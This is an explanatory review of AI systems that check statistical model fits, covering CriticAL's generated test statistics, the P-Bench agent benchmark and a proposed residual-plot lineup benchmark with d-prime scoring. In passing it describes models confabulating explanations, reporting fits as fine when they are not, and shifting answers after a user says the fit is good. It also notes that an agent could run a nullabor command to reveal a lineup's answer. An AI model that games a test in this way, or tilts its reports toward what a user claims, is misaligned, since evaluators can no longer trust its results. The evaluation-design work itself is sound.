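An AI model can check a fitted statistical model without looking at a plot by writing code that calculates some feature of the data, then testing whether data simulated from the fitted model share that feature. Statisticians have long done this, usually with a posterior predictive check. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) traces that check to papers from 1967 and 1984 and a fuller treatment in 1996. Letting a language model decide what to calculate is a newer idea.

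### Turning a critique into a test

Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, describe a system in which GPT-4 Turbo criticizes a fitted model and software tests each criticism. The language model receives a description of the data set and the program that defines the fitted model, but not the data or the predictions. The system then works as follows:

1. The language model writes a short function that calculates a summary statistic, a single number that it suspects the fitted model will get wrong.
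2. The software simulates many data sets from the fitted model and applies the function to each. These are the numerical counterpart of null plots.
3. It applies the same function to the real data and calculates a p-value, the share of simulated data sets that score at least as high.
4. It does this for several statistics, 24 in most of the experiments, and adjusts the p-values for the number tried.
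5. The language model explains each discrepancy in words.

With *m* simulated data sets, the p-value in the third step is

$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[T(y_i^{\text{sim}}) \ge T(y)\big]$$

where *T* is the statistic, *y* is the real data, and the bold 1 counts the simulated data sets that meet the condition.

Suppose a clinic records how many patients miss their appointments on each of 100 days, and the average is two. An analyst fits a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. It predicts about 13.5 days with no missed appointments, but the data have 22. If the language model proposes the share of zeros as its statistic, the p-value is 0.014, because about 14 in every 1,000 data sets simulated from the fitted distribution have at least 22 zeros.

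That result would be evidence against the Poisson distribution if the share of zeros were the only statistic tested. If it was one of 24, the adjustment multiplies the p-value by 24, raising it to 0.33, which is not significant. Thirty days without a missed appointment would still be significant after the adjustment, because fewer than one simulated data set in 50,000 would have so many. The example fixes the mean at 2 for simplicity. CriticAL varies the mean over the values that the data support, so its simulated shares would spread out more and its p-values would be somewhat larger.

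The formula counts only values that are too high. If the clinic had too few zeros, the p-value would be close to 1, so a full check has to look for p-values near 0 and near 1.

### True and false critiques

Li, Vajipey and colleagues compared CriticAL with a language model that criticized the fitted model without any test. They simulated household radon levels that depended on uranium and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. The fitted model used only uranium. The data also included two irrelevant columns, county and soil, whose names suggest they might matter.

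Each critic produced 20 critiques. Only five of CriticAL's were significant at the 1% level, and four of those correctly identified the difference between floors. The fifth correctly identified an error in the fitted model's range of radon values, but not its cause. The critic without a test recommended generic extensions, even though it had received the data and the predictions. Another language model acting on this advice often added every available column, relevant or not.

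The test screens out patterns that the data do not support, but it does not check explanations. Even when a difference between floors is significant, the language model's explanation of its cause could be a confabulation.

A larger experiment measured false alarms using three kinds of sound fitted model and three kinds with a known fault, with 20 new data sets for each. CriticAL's false-alarm rate closely followed the chosen significance level, and at every false-alarm rate it found more real faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance. That check was a weak baseline, because fitting a normal distribution matches its mean and variance to the data, so those two statistics can hardly reveal heavier tails. CriticAL's language model proposed kurtosis, which is sensitive to the tails. The experiment didn't include the critic without a test, so it doesn't show how many false critiques the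 test prevents.

CriticAL also helped a language model improve statistical models that experts had written for real data. The revised models predicted better than the originals by more than two standard errors on 82% of the data sets. They also predicted better by that margin on 53% of the data sets, and worse by that margin on 29%, than revisions guided by a critic that saw only the program, not the data or test results. An AI that knows which assumptions often fail can evidently give useful advice without detecting anything in the data.

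### Fixed checks and their blind spots

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of statistics, mainly the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, instead of letting an AI choose them. They combined these with checks on the fitting software and on how well the fitted model predicted new data, then tried them on 200 faulty programs with 14 types of fault.

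| Checks | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated statistics alone | 56% | 0% |
| All checks that need no reference model | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search over standard models | 78% | 2% |
| All checks, with the correct model as a reference | 88% | 2% |

The last row is an upper bound, since an analyst who already had the correct model would not need the checks. Even in that row, the detection rate varied greatly by fault. The checks caught nearly every Poisson model fitted to counts with too many zeros, but only 26% of the models with a wrong link function (the formula that connects the predictors to the average response). That rate was low because models with the wrong link often still reproduced the features that the statistics measured.

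The results of these checks also helped AI models repair their own work. When nine AI models wrote statistical programs from neutral descriptions, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were misspecified. The seven most capable models then tried to repair their faulty programs without seeing any plots. They repaired 84% after receiving the check results, 71% after a review by another AI, and 46% with no feedback. When told that the program had passed ordinary software tests, they repaired only 36%, apparently because this gave them false confidence.

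*AutoStan* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revises a fitted model, using a score for how well the model predicts new data as feedback. Such a score shows whether a revision helped, but not which assumption is wrong.

### Agents that choose their own tests

An AI that uses calculations instead of plots has to choose a suitable test as well as run it. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, an agent receives a research question and a data set, chooses a method, runs it in R, and reports a p-value and a decision. Some tasks contain traps, such as outliers, unequal variance or clustered observations, that make an obvious method give the wrong answer.

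The researchers also trained two small Qwen models on simulated tasks and called the trained versions Fisher-R1. The models first imitated worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which always included an assumption check. They then practised on their own and were rewarded mostly for getting close to the correct p-value. The table gives the average success rate in a single attempt. "With p-value" means the decision was right and the p-value was close to the reference. For a reference of 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 would count as close.

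| Agent | Easy: decision | Easy: with p-value | Hard: decision | Hard: with p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before training | 61% | 36% | 38% | 13% |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87% | 66% | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen 14B, before training | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |

Training helped a lot, but even the best agent got only a third of the hard tasks fully right. The decision rates are higher because a decision has only two possible values, so an agent can reach the right one with the wrong analysis.

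Miao and colleagues do not report how often the agents missed a violated assumption. The closest figures they give are for tasks in which they had tampered with the data, for example by adding outliers. The published percentages imply that there were 91 such tasks. The 7B agent solved 11 of them before training and 21 afterwards. Across the whole benchmark, the researchers attribute 65 of the trained agent's 213 failures to poor handling of tampered or low-quality data. If all 65 occurred in the 91 tampered tasks, the agent mishandled the data in 71% of those tasks.

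An AI model can notice a problem and still mishandle it, and replacing plots with numbers does not prevent this. In one task, a few outliers created an apparent link between the number of mutations in a tumour and the tumour's purity. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but ran an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant link. The AI in Posit's diamond experiment made a similar mistake when it ignored a correct description of a plot it had been given.

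### Adding a chart to a calculation

EDAgent, the system in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, uses both numbers and plots. It calculates a result, looks for ways the result could be misleading, and draws a chart to check before settling on an interpretation. In car sales data, it found a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales. The scatter plot showed an isolated point, a Dodge Viper with about 450 horsepower and low sales, so EDAgent warned that the correlation might depend on that one car.

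The obvious next step is to recalculate the correlation without the Viper. EDAgent can only recommend this, because it cannot run a new calculation in response to what it finds in a chart. A program that routinely recalculated the correlation with each car left out in turn would have measured the Viper's influence without any chart.

The evaluation covers 87 reports, each scored once by GPT-5.1, which also draws and interprets the charts for EDAgent. GPT-5.1 gave 93% of the reports full marks for using charts to check the statistics. It gave 70% full marks for what the charts contributed, but the researchers never produced versions without charts, so it compared each report with a hypothetical one. These scores therefore don't show that the charts added anything. The researchers could test this by having the system write each report with and without charts, then asking independent experts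 which conclusions are correct.

### Faults that nobody thought to measure

Lineups and simulated statistics use the same reference distribution, so a researcher can draw each simulated data set as a panel or reduce it to a number. The number is easier to repeat because the same function always gives the same value, and a computer can compare the observed value with thousands of simulated ones instead of 19 null plots. The analyst also controls the false-alarm rate. With very large data sets, however, a computed check can be oversensitive to trivial faults, a criticism also made of conventional tests.

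However, a statistic can reveal only problems that affect what it measures. Suppose the clinic's data have 13 days without a missed appointment, almost exactly as many as the Poisson distribution predicts, but all 13 come at the end because the recording system had broken. The share of zeros would not reveal the problem, but a plot of the counts in date order would show it at once. The length of the longest run of zeros would also reveal it, but only if someone thought to calculate it.

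CriticAL's language model can propose many statistics, but each one makes the correction for multiple tests stricter. With 24 statistics and an overall 5% level, each needs a p-value below about 0.002 to count as significant. A lineup tests every visible feature at once, with a single error rate of one in 20. The result still depends on the choice of plot, since a histogram of the clinic's counts would hide the broken recorder just as the share of zeros does.

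CriticAL also misses some faults because it does not see the data. In a data set on mesquite bushes, the fitted model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative. CriticAL often failed to suggest a suitable transformation, whereas a plot of the predictions would have shown the problem. But hiding the data keeps the p-values valid, because the language model cannot pick a statistic to match an oddity it has already seen.

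An analyst can let the AI look at plots and still get valid p-values by splitting the data. The AI examines plots of one half and writes a statistic for anything suspicious, and the software tests that statistic on the other half. This allows a valid test of a fault that no one foresaw, but leaves fewer observations for each stage. For the broken recorder, a random split would work better than a split by date, which would leave all the zeros in one half.

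### Does an AI gain from looking?

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of charts and printed output in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*. They gave AI agents 200 questions about business data. All the agents in the main conditions could run code, but some received only its printed output and others only the charts it drew. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with charts. Charts were better for changes over time, patterns and anomalies, while printed output was better for exact values and for questions with conditions.

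This suggests that charts help with the kind of task that matters for diagnosis. But the agents drew their own charts and could have printed calculated values on them, so they may not have relied on shape alone. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) found that removing the plot hardly affected how well AI models described a time series, whereas removing the numbers printed on the plot had a much larger effect.

In the same experiment by Wang and colleagues, some agents could choose whether to use a chart. Two GPT-5.6 models each used one in only two of the 200 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 98 tasks. Skipping the chart may be sensible when the question is about exact values. In *PlotGround* (2026), an agent answered 90.0% of 500 such questions correctly from figures, 97.4% from tables and 98.2% from both, so adding figures to the tables gained at most four correct answers.

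Plots have a clearer advantage over long lists of numbers. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) tested four older AI models on the same heart recordings, shown either as plots or as text. All four did 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points better with plots, mainly because the text was so long. This gain may not carry over to an AI that can run code, because it doesn't have to read the list.

*Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to model checking. Its system searches for a statistical model of a series of measurements. In one example, the system plotted the residuals, detected a repeating pattern that the current model had missed, and proposed a better model. Removing the images generally made the final predictions worse, but it also removed the AI judge that scored the candidate models' plots, so the system chose between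 candidates using only a standard formula. In a separate comparison on four data sets, adding that judge hardly changed the error on two, greatly reduced it on one and increased it on the other.

A better test would keep the calculations the same and change only the picture. An AI would receive simulated data sets, some with faults and some without, and the results of its own code. It would then see the correct residual plot, a plot from a sound fit, or no plot. The plots should have no printed results, and the variables should have neutral names. *See or Recall* (2025) uses a similar design for ordinary charts. It removes the plot, the meaningful labels or both to separate seeing from prior knowledge.

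The AI has gained from looking at the plot if it detects more faults when shown the correct plot, without raising more false alarms, and the plot from a sound fit gives no such benefit. The gain should be largest for faults its statistics did not measure, such as the broken recorder, and close to zero for faults they already capture.

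## Giving lineups to multimodal models

Some automated systems already use a multimodal AI to criticize fitted models from plots. *VESTA* (2026) describes one in which the AI receives posterior-predictive plots, which show data simulated from a fitted model alongside the real data. The AI must describe what each plot shows and suggest reasons for any discrepancies. But the prompt also includes a score for how well each fitted model predicts, so the AI could tell that a model fits badly without reading the plot.

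No published study appears to have given lineups of diagnostic plots to general multimodal models, so the experiment described here is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately with other kinds of images.

### The closest existing test

*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 multimodal models on plots that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers. Many of the plots show measurements with a fitted curve, and one question is whether the fit is reliable, unreliable or absent. The researchers say that answering it requires no knowledge of physics, only judging whether the curve matches the data.

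General models scored between 33%, the score expected from guessing, and 84%. InternVL3-38B labeled 74% of the unreliable fits reliable, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for only 6%. InternVL3-38B also confabulated a judgment for 91% of the plots that had no fitted curve, labeling the fit unreliable.

When multimodal models read calibration plots from experiments with poor settings, they reported that everything was as expected in 61% of cases. With residual plots they might instead report too many faults, because the residual plots printed in textbooks mostly show a fault. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, so a test with residual plots has to measure both missed faults and false alarms.

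Unlike the calibration questions, a lineup tests whether chance could have produced the mismatch between the curve and the data, because it includes null plots for comparison.

### What the panels must have in common

Suppose the labels on a residual plot show that a regression predicts household spending from income. An AI that has learned that spending usually varies more among richer households can answer "unequal variance" without using the plotted points. In a lineup, all 20 panels have the same labels, so the labels can't identify the data plot. An AI that finds it much more often than one time in 20 across many new data sets must be using the image. Lineups don't test the AI's explanations or its willingness to update, which need separate tests.

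This reasoning fails if the data plot differs from the null plots in some way unrelated to the fault. For example, null plots made from plain random draws have a slight tilt that the data plot lacks. Residual rotation removes this tilt.

The vertical scale can also reveal which panel is real. When Ford draws the panels by hand in the University of Virginia Library tutorial, he sets the scale from the real residuals. This is harmless there because the reader already knows which panel is real. In a true lineup, only the null plots would have points outside the frame, so the scale should come from all 20 panels together.

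*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) warns that it can be hard to make null plots that differ from the data plot only in the feature being tested. Simulation makes this easier because the researchers control how both the real and the null data are generated.

### The conditions

The data sets should be new and contain known faults of varying strength. Weng and colleagues found that models became better at locating the odd icon in a grid as its difference from the others grew from barely perceptible to clear, so a score at one fault strength would depend heavily on the strength chosen. Researchers could reuse the missing curves and unequal variances that Li and colleagues showed to people, which would provide a human baseline. They could also score the same panels with the trained network in Li and colleagues' software.

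Researchers should also make a sound twin of each faulty data set, using the same predictor values and random errors but leaving out the fault. They can then replace the faulty plot in the lineup with the twin's plot and keep the other 19 panels the same. If the AI chooses that panel both times, the fault can't be the reason. The researchers should scale the residuals in every panel to the same overall size, or the twin may stand out because its points are less spread out.

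| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| New data with faults of varying strength | How strong a fault must be before the AI finds it |
| Null-only lineups, with "none" as a possible answer | How often the AI reports a difference when there is nothing to find |
| The same panels in a new order | Whether the choice follows the plot or its position |
| One plot at a time | Whether the AI can read a plot without comparing it with others |
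| Each panel as a separate image | Whether small panels are the problem |
| Misleading variable names | Whether expectations about the subject affect the answer |
| A claim that the fit is good | Whether the user's opinion affects the answer |
| Image and code tools on or off | How much measurement adds to looking |

In both null-only and ordinary lineups, the AI should say whether any panel stands out and which panel it would choose if it had to pick one. The first answer shows how readily it reports a difference. Researchers can compare the second with the one-in-20 chance of guessing correctly.

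Misleading variable names are most useful for testing explanations. Suppose the panels are labelled "income" and "spending", but the fault in the statistical model is a missing curve. An AI that relies on what it expects from those names may choose the right panel but report unequal variance. It could also choose a null plot that happens to fan out.

The calibration study suggests another condition to test, in which an AI sees a few plots labelled as null before judging a single residual plot. The labelled plots would show it what chance variation looks like without making it search 20 panels. When Cao and colleagues showed models a labelled example of each possible outcome before the test plot, Claude Opus 4.6's diagnosis score rose from 60.5% to 89.4%, but Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 18 points.

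### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

In the simplest case, the AI gets a single plot and reports whether the fitted model has a fault. The hit rate, *H*, is the proportion of faulty fits for which it reports a fault, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the proportion of sound fits for which it does. Both rates are needed, because an AI that always reports a fault has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 1.

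Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of how well an observer tells the cases apart and a measure of which answer it favours:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z* is 0 for 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. The first measure, d-prime, is zero if the AI reports faults equally often in faulty and sound fits. The second, the criterion, is negative if the AI leans towards reporting a fault and positive if it leans towards reporting none.

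Suppose one hypothetical AI reports a fault in 90% of faulty fits and 75% of sound ones, so its d-prime is 1.28 − 0.67, or about 0.6. Another reports a fault in only 60% of faulty fits but also in only 5% of sound ones, so its d-prime is higher, at about 1.9.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 75% | 5% |
| d-prime | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Criterion | −1.0 | 0.7 |
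| Accuracy if half the fits are faulty | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Share of reported faults that are real, if 30% of fits are faulty | 34% | 84% |

If an analyst checked 200 regressions, 60 of them faulty, the first AI would give 159 warnings, 105 of them false, and miss six faults. The second would give 43 warnings, seven of them false, and miss 24 faults. If missed faults are a serious problem, making the second AI less cautious would be better than using the first. If its d-prime stayed the same and its hit rate rose to 90%, the same as the first AI's, its false-alarm rate would be about 27%, compared with 75% for the first.

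*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses the same measures for recognizing individual animals, calls a d-prime of 0.5 weak, 1 moderate and 2 strong. Because *z* is infinite for perfect scores, the paper adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. An AI with no false alarms in 50 sound fits would then have a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

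Precise estimates require a fair number of plots. With 100 faulty fits and 100 sound ones, the 95% confidence interval for a d-prime of 1.9 runs from about 1.4 to 2.4.

### Good eyesight and a bad threshold

An AI can be good at telling two kinds of image apart and still give many wrong answers if it is biased towards one answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a photograph or an AI-generated image. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated images but also called 23% of the photographs generated. GPT-5.6 Sol was biased towards answering "photograph". Fable 5 had a higher d-prime, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, at 3.4 compared with Sol's 3.1. But its accuracy, with photographs and generated images weighted equally,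 was 89%, compared with Sol's 93%. People of all ages had almost no bias towards either answer.

An AI with a similar bias might detect bends in residual plots very well but call too many of them faults. Long and Kay suggest rewards and penalties to encourage participants to set a better threshold. With an AI, the prompt could state the penalty for each kind of error. Researchers could then check whether the criterion moves towards zero while d-prime stays about the same.

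The same measures show how a user's claim affects the AI's answers. Suppose the second AI is told that the fit is good, and its hit rate falls from 60% to 40% while its false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1.6%. Its d-prime is still about 1.9, so the claim has made it more cautious about reporting a bad fit but no worse at telling good fits from bad ones. If the hit rate had fallen while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, d-prime would have fallen too, and the claim would have made the AI worse at telling them apart.

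*GeoContext* (2026) tests whether models confirm false claims about a location, and varies how far the claimed place is from the true one. It reports the distance below which a model can't reliably distinguish true claims from false ones. For residual plots, the equivalent would be the smallest effect size at which d-prime reaches 1, measured with and without a claim about the plot. An analyst could use that number more easily than an average over faults of every strength.

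### Scoring a whole lineup

An AI can correctly say that a lineup has an odd panel and then name the wrong one. Long and Kay count this as a hit in their reanalysis of four-panel lineups. One participant named a panel in 36 of the 48 lineups with an odd panel and in 15 of the 48 without one, which gives a d-prime of 1.16. Some of those 36 choices may have been the wrong panel. A 20-panel lineup has many more wrong panels to choose from, so researchers should report separately how often the AI names any panel and how often it names the right one.

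A d-prime from single plots also predicts how often an AI should choose correctly from a lineup. If each panel gives it an impression of how faulty the plot looks, and it chooses the panel with the strongest impression, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The integral adds up the chances that the data plot gives an impression of strength *x* and that all 19 null plots give weaker ones. The first invented AI should find the data plot 14% of the time, and the second 52%.

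If the second AI found it only 20% of the time, it would be losing information when reading and comparing 20 panels. At 80%, the null plots would be helping, perhaps by showing that a triangle is normal for these predictors.

### Scoring the explanations

The AI should describe the pattern that made it choose a panel, and then name the likely fault in the fitted model. Researchers should score the two answers separately, because a correct description can lead to a wrong diagnosis. They can check the description against the points in the chosen panel and the diagnosis against the fault they planted.

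In the portrait study, the models gave a reason with each answer. The visual cues they mentioned tended to agree with their verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were right, so a sensible explanation is not enough to show that an answer is correct.

Some explanations will also be correct by luck. Suppose an AI finds the data plot in 40 lineups, 30 with a missing curve and 10 with unequal variance, and reports a missing curve every time. Its explanations are right 75% of the time, even though they don't depend on the fault. Shuffling the explanations among the 40 lineups exposes this, because they are still right 75% of the time. Only a score higher than the shuffled score shows that the explanations depend on the fault.

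A person or a model has to sort free-text explanations. In their experiment with blank and mismatched charts, Li and colleagues had a Gemini model judge the answers about clusters and outliers, and people checked about 10% of all evaluations. For lineups, the judge should sort each explanation into a category such as "missing curve", "unequal variance" or "unclear", which software can then compare with the planted fault. The judge should see only the explanation, because a judge who knows the planted fault might be lenient towards explanations that come close to it.

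A lineup with two faulty panels would test more directly whether the AI connects the words in the prompt to what the plots show. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* describes experiments that use such lineups to find which of two competing patterns people notice more. One panel could show a curve that the statistical model missed, another could show unequal variance, and the other 18 could be null plots. The prompt would ask for the curve in half the trials and for the unequal variance in the other half. An AI that chose whichever panel looked oddest, regardless of the prompt, would pick the wrong faulty panel about as often as the right one.

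### Asking before and after

To test whether an AI updates its diagnosis in response to lineup evidence, researchers could first ask it to diagnose a single residual plot. A fresh instance should then choose a panel from the lineup, because the first instance has seen the data plot and might recognize it. Finally, researchers would show the first instance the lineup, tell it which panel is the data plot and which one the fresh instance chose, and ask for a diagnosis again.

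The harmless triangle would make a good test case. An AI that sees the plot alone may reasonably report unequal variance, but it should withdraw that diagnosis once it sees the same triangle in all 20 panels. Researchers also need cases in which the lineup supports a correct first diagnosis, because otherwise an AI that withdraws every diagnosis would get full marks. To test whether an AI can accept that it missed a fault, they could use plots that it first calls fine but that the fresh instance then picks out because of a faint curve.

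The AI could also give the probability of a fault each time. Suppose the fresh instance finds 60% of faults of this strength, and the first instance starts at 50%. A correct choice from the lineup should raise the first instance's answer to about 92%, and a wrong choice should lower it to about 30%. The change should be smaller if the first answer already used the plot, because the lineup then adds only the comparison with the null plots.

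An AI may change its answer just because it is asked twice, since it could take the second question as a hint that it was wrong. A control group should therefore get the second question without any new evidence. Another group could see the lineup without being told what the fresh instance chose. In Posit's experiments, the main instance typically doubted the description that a second instance gave it, so an AI might ignore the other instance's choice but still respond to the panels themselves.

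### Small panels

Twenty panels in one image leave few pixels for each, and a multimodal model may shrink the image further. The trained network can read residual plots at 32 × 32 pixels, but a general model may not be able to. A simple check is to ask the AI whether the leftmost point in a given panel lies above or below zero. If it often gets this wrong, its lineup score shows little about how well it can diagnose a fitted model.

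Sending each panel as a separate image solves the resolution problem, but models may then name the wrong panel. In *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026), when models were given several images, their attention was often on the right one but their answers named another. The models in the calibration study also differed in how well they handled several images. Gemini and Gemma kept improving as the number of labelled examples rose from none to five, whereas the Qwen models did best with one.

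The safest format is to have the AI rate each panel in a separate conversation, from 0 for no sign of a fault to 100 for an obvious one. Software can then pick the panel with the highest rating, breaking ties at random. With this format, the AI doesn't have to read small panels or compare images. But it takes 20 times as many requests, and the AI loses the benefit of seeing the null plots, so this format should supplement the ordinary lineup, not replace it.

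### Preferred positions

Null-only lineups reveal an AI's preference for certain panels if that preference is constant. But *Logit-Attention Divergence* reports that when models choose among several images, their bias shifts with the position of the right answer. Researchers should therefore show the same panels several times, moving the data plot each time, and compare the success rates.

An AI might also tend to pick certain panel numbers, wherever those panels appear. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) separates a bias toward an answer from a bias toward its letter by shuffling the letters among the options. The panel numbers in a lineup could be shuffled in the same way, so that panel 7 is sometimes in the top left corner and sometimes in the bottom row. The paper also uses a plain grey image to test which effects remain without visual content. A lineup of 20 empty panels would serve the same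 purpose.

Examples in the prompt can affect answers too. In the portrait study, about a quarter of a model's answers changed at least once across six runs with different labelled examples, though some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. A lineup experiment should repeat at least part of the test with different examples and wording.

### Measuring the image with code

An AI with code tools could calculate a test statistic for each panel and choose the panel with the largest value. The condition with tools therefore measures what the whole system can do, and what the AI can see can only be measured without them.

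Lineup software can also reveal the answer. The R package that Ford uses, nullabor, prints a short command that reveals the position of the data plot, and an AI working in the same R session could run it. The researchers should create the images outside that session and give the AI only the picture, with a file name that doesn't hint at the answer.

### Training on lineups

If a lineup benchmark became popular, developers could train their models on it. New data sets would prevent models from relying on memorized answers, but developers could still simulate more lineups to train on. Training can also affect performance on displays unlike the training examples. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* trained GPT-4o to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, in displays with up to 49 other digits. As few as 100 examples improved its accuracy substantially, and it also improved on displays with 50 to 99 other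 digits.

A high score would still be meaningful after such training, since the network that scores residual plots learned entirely from simulations and does detect faults. To test how far the skill extends, researchers could keep some faults, such as curves with many turns, out of any published examples, and change the colours, point sizes and number of panels. An AI that finds the U-shaped curves in the public set but misses an S-shaped curve of the same strength has learned less than its score suggests.

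### From lineups to ordinary analysis

An AI shown a lineup has a hint that there may be something to find, but it gets no such hint when an analyst asks for a regression. Models score low on bluffbench2, Posit's test of subtle faults in ordinary data-analysis sessions, so success with lineups may not carry over to ordinary analysis.

Researchers can measure the difference by using the same data sets three times, in separate conversations. First, the AI chooses a plot from a lineup. Then it sees the data plot alone and says whether the fitted model has a fault. Finally, it fits the regression and draws the residual plot as part of a routine analysis, and the researchers record whether it mentions the fault unprompted.

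Suppose an AI finds the fault in 80 of 100 data sets when given a lineup, 70 when asked directly about the residual plot, and 20 during a routine analysis. In at least 50 data sets, it reported the fault when asked about the plot but not during the routine analysis. The analyst could avoid many of these misses by asking directly about every residual plot. If the scores were 80, 25 and 20, the direct question would hardly help, and the analyst would do better to give the AI null plots for comparison.

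An AI that leaves a slight departure out of its summary may be following good advice. Ford notes that textbooks rank equal variance and normality as the least important assumptions of linear regression, and that one advises against checking the residuals for normality. The routine analysis should therefore include a question whose answer the fault would change, such as a prediction at the end of the range where the fitted line misses a curve.
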